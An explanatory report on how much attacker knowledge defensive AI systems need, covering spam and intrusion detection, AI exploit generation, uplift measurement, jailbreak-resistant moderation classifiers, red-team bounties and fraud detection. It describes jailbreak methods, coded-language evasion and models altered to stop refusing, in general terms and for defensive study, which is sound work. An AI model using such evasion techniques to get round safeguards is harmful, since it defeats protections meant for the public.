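# How much defensive AI systems need to know about attackers

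## What a defensive system can know about attackers

Online platforms use AI systems to remove posts that break their rules, banks use them to stop fraudulent payments, security teams use them to spot intruders and software flaws, and hosting companies use them to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most of these systems are built around a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category, such as fraudulent or legitimate. Nearly all also involve some adversary modeling, which means representing what an attacker does, wants or would do next, so that a defense can recognize or anticipate it.

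Knowledge of attacks can also help attackers, so a practical question is when a defense needs to do more than recognize attacks, and how much more. A spam filter recognizes spam without being able to run a spam campaign. Some defenders want much more than that, up to a model that can break into a computer.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Labeled examples are past cases that someone has marked as harmful or harmless, and a system learns from them to recognize similar ones. Email users supply a labeled example whenever they report a message as spam. Google's *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters* describes Gmail's filtering as machine learning "powered by user feedback".

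A written rule is a policy that defines in words what counts as a violation. For example, Tom Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* defines spam as unsolicited commercial email from a sender the recipient does not know. Someone who had never seen a spam message could apply this rule because it doesn't mention any tricks or typical wording.

Behavior descriptions are general accounts of how attackers operate. Examples are a bank's leaflet on telephone scams and the public catalog of spammers' techniques that, as Fawcett notes, John Graham-Cumming maintains. Working attack ability is the ability to carry out or generate an attack rather than recognize one. A company uses it when it sends its own staff an imitation scam email to see who clicks.

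This division is meant for comparing cases, and the kinds overlap. The imitation scam becomes a labeled example as soon as someone files it as one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a Microsoft benchmark that gives a model reports about real attackers and scores the detection rules it writes from them. In that task, the model turns a description of behavior into something close to a written rule.

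A defense can also work with almost no knowledge of attackers. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) contrasts policy detection, where designers decide in advance which behavior is undesirable, with anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. An account that logs in at an odd hour and reads far more files than usual would raise an alarm, whatever the intruder's goal. The designer instead needs an accurate picture of normal behavior, and even then, plenty of unusual behavior is innocent.

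### Recognizing an attack and producing one

Statisticians have long had a reason to separate recognizing items from producing them. A discriminative classifier learns only the probability of a label given an item, such as the probability that a message is spam. A generative classifier learns how the items in each category are distributed, roughly what spam and ordinary mail look like, and uses this to infer the label. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly and skip the more general one. Long, Servedio and Simon (2007), in *Discriminative Learning can Succeed where Generative Learning Fails*, proved that a discriminative method succeeds on at least one learning problem where no generative method does.

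The advice may not hold for a defender with few recorded attacks, who may do better with some model of what attacks look like. Ng and Jordan compared a matched pair of simple methods, one discriminative and one generative. The discriminative method ends up with the lower error but needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features it looks at. Under certain conditions, the generative method can reach its own final error with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Having such a model is still a long way from being able to attack. Naive Bayes, the generative method in their comparison, treats the words in a message as independent of one another once the category is known, so a message drawn from it would be a jumble of typical spam words.

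Large language models complicate this, because the same model both classifies text and writes it. As a harmless example, *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) tested whether models use the right word for a relative in birthday messages and wedding invitations, in languages including Hindi and Korean. Two of the models also took a version that displayed the candidate words. They did far better at picking the right word than at producing it, on which they scored 36% and 24%. The paper cautions that part of that gap comes from the test's format, since a model choosing from a list doesn't have to get the spelling and script right. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found a gap in the other direction. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the two language models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at telling good answers from bad. Those models are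 old now, but the result is a reason not to infer either ability from the other.

In software security, finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are clearly distinct abilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can abuse, and an exploit is a working means of abusing it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers the flaw, and two hours to turn each one into unauthorized control of the program or system. With standard defenses switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Because every agent was given the flaws, this difference reflects their ability to exploit flaws, not to find them. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and came to a similar view, that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and the clear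 jump was in exploiting them.

But there is a question about a flaw that recognition often leaves open, which is how serious it is. The makers of ExploitGym estimated, in correspondence with Epoch AI, that only 60–70% of their vulnerabilities permit an attacker to run code at all in the default setting. A defender with a long list of flaws and too few engineers would like to know which ones those are. Exploiting a flaw answers the question, and as *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out, an exploit is hard to build but usually cheap to check: it works or it doesn't. (Failure is weaker evidence, since the tester may simply have lacked the skill.)

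GitHub, the code-hosting company, pays outsiders to report flaws and requires a working proof of concept that demonstrates "real exploitation". Its *Raising the bar* announced stricter enforcement of this requirement after a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. A report that describes what a flaw could lead to, without showing that it does, counts as incomplete. The required evidence is therefore itself a small attack. AI developers have also built exploitation into defensive tools. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes an automated pipeline that includes this step and that validated and generated patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

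This reasoning applies more to some flaws than others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) separates flaws that a crash, a memory checker or a crafted input can confirm from flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a record. Someone has to know who was supposed to see the record to recognize the missing check as a flaw. That knowledge is closer to a written rule than to attack skill, and a better attacker would not necessarily have it.

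### Dual use and uplift

An ability is dual use if it serves both defensive and offensive purposes, regardless of how much it helps each side. Wang and colleagues call exploitation "inherently dual-use" because it helps defenders decide which patches to ship first and check that a protection holds, but also lowers the expertise an attacker needs.

Uplift is what a system lets an attacker do beyond what already available tools would allow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes expressing it as a ratio, U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it). The people without the AI still get search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools, because removing these would inflate the result. If they complete 10% of a set of tasks and the people with the AI complete 30%, U is 3. If people without the AI cannot do the task at all,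 the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for the closest scrutiny. The paper also calls for testing the AI alone, to show whether the person contributed anything.

A single ratio can hide what kind of help the attacker received. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore distinguishes between a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack better-defended victims. Developers' own definitions of uplift can be less precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold of "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" and criticizes the company for not specifying how much uplift is material.

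Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* uses a fixed one, attackers with little or no AI, but the alternatives actually available to attackers change. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, produced working exploits for Firefox at roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Suppose the comparison group in the example above had such a model and completed 25% of the tasks. The new system's uplift would fall from 3 to 1.2, though the system itself had not changed. The uplift of 1.2 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release a model, while the uplift of 3 is relevant to how much AI as a whole has added to the danger.

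By this standard, a catalog of tricks that spammers already use helps experienced spammers very little, though it might help a beginner more. A tool that writes new working exploits could help attackers a lot, unless an equally good one is free to download.

### Errors when harm is rare

Defenses also differ in how many mistakes they can tolerate. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 items, 100 of which are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which gives about 1,000 false positives. Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, is 90%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 90 out of about 1,090, or roughly 8%. A person reviewing the flags would go through about eleven harmless items for every harmful one.

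The reason is the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. Writing b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of harmless items wrongly flagged,

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

When b is tiny, the harmless items account for most of the sum. Perfect recall would raise precision in the example only to about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise it to 47%. Overlooking the effect of a tiny b is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated this effect for a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention well before the share fell that low.

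Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers were still publishing detectors with error rates too high for any organization to tolerate. Erbacher applied a false positive figure of 0.37% to one site's network traffic from 2011, assumed an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, and calculated that the site would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation treats every packet of data as a separate item, which is close to the worst case, but the result is large enough to show that the error rate is unworkable.

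The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly. The classifier in the example is 99.9% accurate, and one that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, but warns that both can mislead if the test data contain too many attacks. Erbacher mentions a test set that was 40% attacks, on which the example classifier would have a precision of 99.8%.

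Email spam is an easier case because so much email is spam. An older ITPro article, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, quotes a Google manager who put spam at 50–70% of the messages Gmail receives. At those rates, almost everything the example classifier flagged would be spam. A spam filter's errors still aren't equally harmful. Fawcett observes that a missed spam message is a slight irritation, while a lost legitimate message can be critical. In a search for intruders, the miss may be the more harmful error, so no single balance of precision and recall suits every defense.

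### Opponents who adapt

All these figures describe a classifier at one moment, facing one mix of items. Ordinary machine learning assumes that future data will resemble the training data, and the usual test of a classifier, on a held-back part of the same data, depends on that assumption. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explains that this assumption fails in security because an adversary may alter the data to mislead the system.

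Spam sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett describes a flood of spam in April 2003 advertising playing cards of Iraq's most wanted men. The words that identified it soon lost most of their usefulness to filters. Spammers also change their messages to evade filters. When filters began to look for telltale phrases, spammers disguised the phrases so that people could still read them but simple filters could not. Fawcett notes that spammers have a strong interest in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail. Each improvement in the filter therefore gives them a reason to change what they send, whereas a photograph of a cat doesn't change because a classifier has learned to recognize cats. Researchers can model a contest between classifier and attacker as a formal game.

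*Wild Patterns* (2017) describes the usual course of events as a reactive arms race, in which the attacker studies the defense and crafts an attack, then the designer studies the attack and repairs the defense. Labeled examples suit this approach, but they become available only after somebody has been attacked. In a proactive defense, the designer instead simulates likely attacks and prepares for them beforehand. This can increase false positives because, as Axelsson warned, a pattern broadened to catch more variations of an attack may also catch more harmless activity. Proactive defense also requires more knowledge. The designer needs at least a behavior description to simulate an attack, and comes closer to having working attack ability as the simulation becomes more realistic.

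## Content moderation with written rules and test attacks

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages or chatbot replies break a platform's rules. Three of the methods developers have published for giving a system the knowledge to do this differ sharply in how much they rely on simulated attacks. One gives the system only a written policy when it makes a decision. Another has people write posts intended to fool the classifier, and a third uses an AI model to write them. If a good policy were enough, the simulated attacks would be unnecessary.

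### Reading the policy at the moment of decision

Moderation teams have usually trained classifiers on thousands of examples that people labeled according to a policy. These classifiers don't take the policy as input, so changing a rule means retraining them. As an alternative, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two language models that anyone can download and that apply whatever policy a developer supplies.

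Suppose a video game forum wants to find posts about cheating. Its moderators write a policy defining what counts as a violation and what doesn't. The forum's software sends the model this policy with each post. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then classifies the post. The forum's software acts on the result, for example by deleting the post, passing it to a person or leaving it alone. If the model keeps flagging harmless jokes, the moderators reword the policy and try again without retraining the model.

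The developer supplies only written rules, but OpenAI used labeled examples to develop the method. It first built an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, training a model by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. This taught the model how to apply policies in general, so a new policy can cover a kind of abuse that nobody has collected examples of. OpenAI recommends the approach for new or quickly changing harms, and for platforms with too few examples to train a classifier.

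OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from an internal test that gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was correct under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, against 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores. A model that is right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would pass such a test only 47% of the time. On a public set of moderation examples from 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models reached an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

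None of those tests included a conventional classifier, though OpenAI acknowledges that one trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with Iris, a classifier that their company, Reflection, trained to review conversations between people and AI assistants. Iris learned 14 categories of harm from about 60,000 labeled records and another 107,000 that a larger model had scored, and it takes no policy as input. The researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the same policy in writing. Iris had an F1 of 88.8% on users' requests and 89.0% on the assistants' replies, compared with 76.5% and 67.9% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which also used about three times as much computation per item.

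Reflection created the policy, the classifier and the main test, so Iris had been trained to apply that policy to particular cases and its competitors had not. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, the gap between the two models was somewhat smaller, at 81.6% to 72.2%.

The same study contains the best evidence for relying on a written policy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model, read Reflection's policy and reached an F1 of 88.5% on requests, almost the same as Iris, using about five times the computation. When the researchers limited every model to flagging 5% of safe items, however, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for Iris and 66.1% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning models tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard for a moderation team to separate doubtful cases from clear ones. Iris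 produces graded scores, so the team can adjust the threshold to suit the number of reviewers it has.

Nearly half the requests in Reflection's test were harmful. If one in a thousand were harmful, only about 1.5% of Iris's flags would be correct at the same 5% false-positive limit.

### Long policies with exceptions

Real policies also contain rules that modify other rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name every rule that a conversation had broken. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The easiest policy had about 16 independent rules. The next had about 29, including exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The hardest had about 33 and expressed them through invented concepts, so that a model could not rely on what it had already learned about harm. The table shows how often two of the models named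 exactly the right set of broken rules.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

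The scoring is strict, because the average conversation broke about six rules and a single mistake counted as failure. Still, the jump from 2.0% to 42.3% suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard could apply many of the rules but had trouble combining them. Checking one rule at a time takes more computation, and in this test the researchers had already identified which parts of the policy were relevant to each rule, which a moderation team would have to do itself.

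Language models wrote the conversations and policies for SafePyramid and voted on the correct answers. Human experts reviewed a sample and agreed with more than 90% of the answers. When the rules were independent, a common mistake was to react to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether they were denying it. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes treated a chatbot's report of someone else's view as the chatbot's own. Such mistakes can occur when nobody is trying to evade moderation, and it isn't clear that showing the model more attacks would correct them.

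### People who write posts to fool a classifier

Deliberate evasion is a different problem, and researchers were paying people to simulate it before language models could apply a policy well. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech in *Learning from the Worst*. They started with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model by present standards, and trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Annotators then tried to write hateful posts that the classifier would pass and harmless posts that it would flag, and they saw each result immediately. At the end of the round, the researchers added the new posts to the training data and trained a new classifier, which the annotators then tried to fool.

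Twenty annotators produced 41,255 entries over four rounds. From the second round onward, half the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label of an existing post. For example, replacing the name of an ethnic group with "the local council" can turn a hateful statement into an ordinary complaint. In the last two rounds, the annotators also took ideas from real hateful content and rewrote what they used.

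The annotators could produce working attacks, and for the second round the researchers also gave them behavior descriptions, as a list of known weaknesses. The classifier received only labeled examples.

Entries fooled the classifier 54.7% of the time in the first round and 27.7% in the fourth. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The annotators became more skilled, which made the later classifiers look worse than they were, but they also wrote the edited posts without live feedback, which probably made those posts easier to classify.

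On separate test posts from the fourth round, the original classifier scored 60.9 out of 100, the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. A classifier trained only on the roughly 8,000 posts from the second round scored 74.9. On this test, training on a few thousand posts aimed at a classifier's weaknesses therefore worked better than training on hundreds of thousands collected without regard to them. The test favors classifiers trained within the project, since the same team wrote both the training and test posts. The researchers had noticed that classifiers picked up the habits of individual annotators, so they took about half of each test set from people whose posts were not in the training data.

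Accuracy on HateCheck, an outside suite of 29 kinds of test, rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the final one. But HateCheck tests for weaknesses similar to those on the list the annotators received, so it wasn't a fully independent check.

The HateCheck results also show a drawback of training on attacks. After the first round, in which 65% of the new entries were hateful, the classifier recognized 91% of HateCheck's hateful posts but only 67% of its harmless ones, a smaller share than before. The final classifier recognized 95% of the hateful posts and 93% of the harmless ones. The researchers added the edited pairs between these two versions, which may explain the recovery, but they added other new posts at the same time.

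Subtle abuse remained hard to catch. Across the last three rounds, the classifiers missed about 18% of threats but 46% of posts that expressed hostility indirectly.

### Attacks written by a model

Vidgen and colleagues needed four months of trained annotators' time. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a language model to write the attacks instead. They wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to provide harmful information despite its safeguards. They were mainly concerned about information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

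The process begins with a "constitution", a set of written rules that lists forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden, while explaining high-school chemistry is permitted. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, writes requests covering each category, then writes harmful and harmless replies. Another model filters out any accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and have it write new attacks.

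After adding a large amount of ordinary, harmless text, they train one classifier to check requests and another to check replies. The second updates its estimate of whether the reply is harmful as the chatbot writes, and can stop the reply partway through. The method uses all four kinds of knowledge at different stages. Written rules define the harm, behavior descriptions guide a model with working attack ability, and the classifiers learn from the resulting labeled examples.

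Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical.

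The researchers then built a version that needed less computation, focused on chemical weapons, and had a constitution that permitted many more subjects. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the chatbot's own safety training. It refused an additional 0.38% of real conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased computation by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, so the low refusal rate and the result of the human test belong to different systems. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

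### The 2026 successor and coded language

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system after further testing exposed weaknesses. The old reply classifier saw only the reply, and coded or disguised language can make a harmful reply look innocent. Among other changes, the new classifier reads the reply together with the request, which makes the hidden meaning easier to recognize.

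The table shows the design at four stages. An attack counted as successful if it obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Successful attacks found | Attacks found per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
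| Cheap classifier first, costly one second | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Reading both sides of the conversation roughly halved the rate of successful attacks, but the numbers are small. If the first two designs were equally strong, a difference at least this favorable to the second would appear about one time in four. The benefit may also be limited to chatbots, where the request is always available, because a moderator looking at a public post may have nothing comparable to read.

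The reduction in computation is much more certain. The final design relies on a probe, a very simple classifier that reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing its reply. The probe calculates a weighted sum, z = w · a + b, where a is the list of those numbers and w and b are learned in training, and converts z into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for one open model, this takes about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% extra computation for one of its larger models. OpenAI also reduces computation by using small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner will review, although safety reasoning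 has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computation in some recent launches.

How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of queries. Relative to that rate, the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate designs also refused fewer queries than the final one.

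Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They hadn't found one in the third design either, but experts outside the bounty program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. One group's failure to break a classifier is therefore limited evidence about what a more skilled group could do.

### Is a good policy enough?

A written rule doesn't depend on typical wording, so a model that understands both the rule and the language should recognize a disguised violation even if it has never seen that disguise. DeepSeek's result on Reflection's test shows that a capable model with a written policy can come close to a specially trained classifier, at least when the team can accept its false positives.

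Sharma and colleagues tested the idea against jailbreaks by instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier, without further training. They tried three versions, one of which included 32 examples. Their trained classifiers, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less to run. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from simulated attacks and how much from training of any kind. In an experiment that comes closer to separating the two, they varied the number of ways they transformed the training examples. Detection generally improved as they added more transformations, even for attacks that used none of them, so the classifiers had learned more than how to recognize those specific transformations.

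Those models date from 2024, and a current model might follow a policy much better under attack. But in SafePyramid, even GPT-5.5 often misapplied a long policy when evasion wasn't part of the test. A fair test today would give a strong current model a short, clear policy and compare it with a classifier trained on simulated attacks, using new attacks and the same limit on false positives for both.

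Simulated attacks don't replace good rules, either. Anthropic's researchers found they had to specify what was permitted as well as what was forbidden, or the classifiers refused too much. Expanding the list of permitted subjects helped make their prototype usable. In their work and that of Vidgen and colleagues, the attacks helped the classifier catch disguised harm, while well-chosen harmless examples kept it from flagging everything that looked similar.

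A platform's need for test attacks depends on how hard people will try to get around its rules. A product review site that wants to remove off-topic posts probably needs only written rules, since few people will work hard to get an off-topic review published. A chatbot that could reveal dangerous information may face people willing to spend a hundred hours on a single jailbreak, so the evidence favors simulating such attacks first.

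### Who holds the model that writes the attacks

In Anthropic's method, the company holds the helpful-only model. The deployed classifier needs only the results of the training, and it outputs a score rather than an attack. Stealing it would not give someone a tool for writing jailbreaks, though they could study it for weaknesses. This arrangement limits the ability to produce working attacks to a few people inside the company, but outsiders can't fully check or repeat the work. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to keep the system secure.

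Smaller developers can also have such a model. To produce harmful replies for its test, Reflection used some models that had been altered to stop refusing. A smaller platform could do the same, but it would then have to secure the model and its output. It could instead download a finished classifier such as Iris, or use gpt-oss-safeguard with its own policy, and leave the attack writing to others.

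### Publishing the rules

Developers disagree less about publishing their policies than about publishing other information. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) provides ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. Anthropic's researchers included example constitutions in a paper but withheld other details from it.

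Publishing the rules lets users know what they may post and lets outsiders criticize the rules. It also shows determined rule-breakers exactly what is allowed, which makes it easier for them to write posts that barely comply. People who want to post plainly forbidden material learn less, because they usually already know it is forbidden.

A downloadable classifier or a collection of successful test attacks could help a malicious person more. Before releasing their posts and classifiers, Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that such a person could study the classifiers to learn what moderation tools miss. They thought the risk was small because earlier research had already reported the weaknesses they described. They also argued that their dataset was too small to train a useful generator of hate speech, but that matters less now that general-purpose language models can write fluent text without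 the dataset.

An attacker, however, learns little from a classifier's overall error rate about which items will get through, while a platform needs error rates to choose a threshold and plan for human review. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish an evaluation of a classifier that looks for new child sexual abuse images rather than matching known ones. They argue that platforms have long depended on a handful of such classifiers with almost no public evidence of how well they work.

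None of these works measured evasion before and after a policy became public. The closest evidence is Anthropic's first human test, in which the researchers described the system's design to the attackers and, after a first submission, usually told them which of their answers had succeeded. The attackers still found no universal jailbreak, so a moderation system can evidently withstand that much disclosure. But the test can't show how much the information helped the attackers, because it had no uninformed group for comparison.

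## Fraud detection when fraudsters adapt

Fraudulent payments are harder to identify than posts that break a platform's rules, which a moderator can often judge from the post alone. A purchase with a stolen card can match an honest one in amount, merchant and time of day, and the record doesn't show whether the cardholder agreed to it. A fraud system has to infer consent from the circumstances of the purchase, many of which the fraudster can change.

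### From a payment to a decision

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud system of Ant International, a payment company whose services include Antom and AlipayHK. When a customer pays by card, Ant's software gathers features, the facts its model will use. Some, such as the amount, describe the payment. Others summarize what the same user, card and device have done before, and how the user is connected to other users. The model turns the features into a risk score, and a separate program combines the score with the company's current rules to reach a decision. Most such systems can approve the payment, block it or hold it for review. Ant allows 250 milliseconds for the whole sequence, so any human review has to come later.

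Someone still has to decide how high a score must be before the system intervenes. Ant sets this threshold with a budget that lets the system intervene in 0.5% of payments. In a 2026 test, the 0.5% of payments that Ant's newest model scored highest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for an older model. Even so, if one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, about 94% of the new model's interventions would affect honest customers.

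### Late and missing labels

Card companies learn about much of their fraud from customers. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar charge disputes it, and the bank may reverse the payment, which the industry calls a chargeback. The dispute can come weeks or months after the payment, and until then the fraud looks like an honest purchase in the training data. Some victims never notice the fraud, and some customers dispute charges they did make. A blocked payment produces no chargeback, so the company may never find out whether blocking it was right.

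Ant avoided this last problem for the first eight weeks of its test. It randomly assigned payments to three models, which scored them without intervening, and waited to see which payments were fraudulent. The recall figures above come from this stage. From August to mid-October, each model made real decisions under the same 0.5% budget. Chargebacks, as a share of the money paid, were 28% lower under the newest model than under the older one.

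Ant reports a larger headline figure, a 37.88% cut in losses across the businesses in the test over the full four months. The 28% is easier to interpret because the models made decisions only in the second stage. Ant stopped counting on October 25, before many disputes over October payments would have arrived, but the delay should affect both models about equally.

Old labels also become less useful as behavior changes. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the financial company Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million users, but used only 25 months of data. Older records reflect products and habits that may no longer exist, so training on them can make a model worse. Fraud records can become outdated even sooner, since fraudsters have a reason to drop any method that stops working.

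### What ordinary behavior can teach

Companies have far more records of ordinary behavior than of known fraud, and they can learn from those records without modeling fraudsters. Ant first trained part of its fraud model on payment histories without fraud labels, by having it match the first part of a history with a summary of what happened next. This helped most at AlipayHK, which had only 732 fraud examples for training. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained model found 27.8% of the fraud within the 0.5% budget, while the same design without pretraining found 10.4% with all the labels.

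Visa has trained a model to predict a cardholder's next transaction, including the merchant, the place and the amount. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) used about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders. Visa says the model was 111% better than its deployed system at detecting abnormal behavior in offline tests, on a measure it doesn't disclose. A version trained only to recognize abnormal transactions was already 96% better, so the broader training, which included predicting ordinary purchases, improved detection by about 8% over that version. Visa says another of its models, *TransactionGPT* (2025), also beat a production system at detecting anomalies.

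General-purpose language models are poorly suited to payment records. Ostroukhov and colleagues point out that writing a payment out as text makes it much longer, and that language models split numbers into fragments that obscure their size. Visa's researchers, however, improved TREASURE further by using a language model to supply starting values for its categories. Language models are better suited to reading the messages that persuade victims to pay, but card companies usually don't have those messages.

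An unusual payment is often innocent. TREASURE's top prediction for the next merchant was right only 14% of the time, so most purchases differed from it. Fraud can also look normal. A scam victim may send the money from their own phone and account, and some fraudsters build up routine activity on an account before misusing it.

Han and colleagues note that Revolut's model, which processes each customer's history separately, also had difficulty with money laundering, where much of the evidence lies in the connections between accounts.

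### Fraud as a game

A model of normal behavior doesn't predict how a fraudster will respond to it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) includes that response by modeling detection as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains utility from correct decisions, loses it from mistakes, and may also lose some when it measures a feature. Adversary can change malicious items, losing utility with each change, and gains utility when one passes as innocent. Innocent items stay unchanged.

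Adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get an item past the classifier, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. A spammer, for example, won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product. Classifier can then work backwards. If A(x) is what Adversary turns an original item x into, the probability that a malicious item arrives in the form x′ is

P(x′ | malicious, after changes) = sum of P(x | malicious) over every x for which A(x) = x′.

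For each item, Classifier adds up the probabilities of all the malicious items that Adversary would have disguised to look like it. An innocent-looking item can therefore be suspect if a disguised attack would look the same.

Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters against a simulated spammer, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the original spam messages. When the spammer could add words, with a penalty for doing so, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the changes missed 93 and flagged no legitimate messages. When the spammer could only substitute synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the one designed for the changes missed 164. Both improvements depended on giving the filter exact information about how the spammer would choose the changes. When the two sides kept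 responding to each other, they never reached a stable state, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which a player called Jury first publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A second player, Contestant, has features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y) that both players know. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes x to y when f(y) = +1 and c(x, y) is less than 2. Jury wants its decision after the change to match the true label of the original x.

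The paper opens with the example of a school that predicts applicants' success from the number of books in their homes, which parents can exploit by buying books. Suppose no family would buy more than 20. A school that wants the families who started with at least 100 can publish a cutoff of 120, which those families can reach but a family that started with 99 can't.

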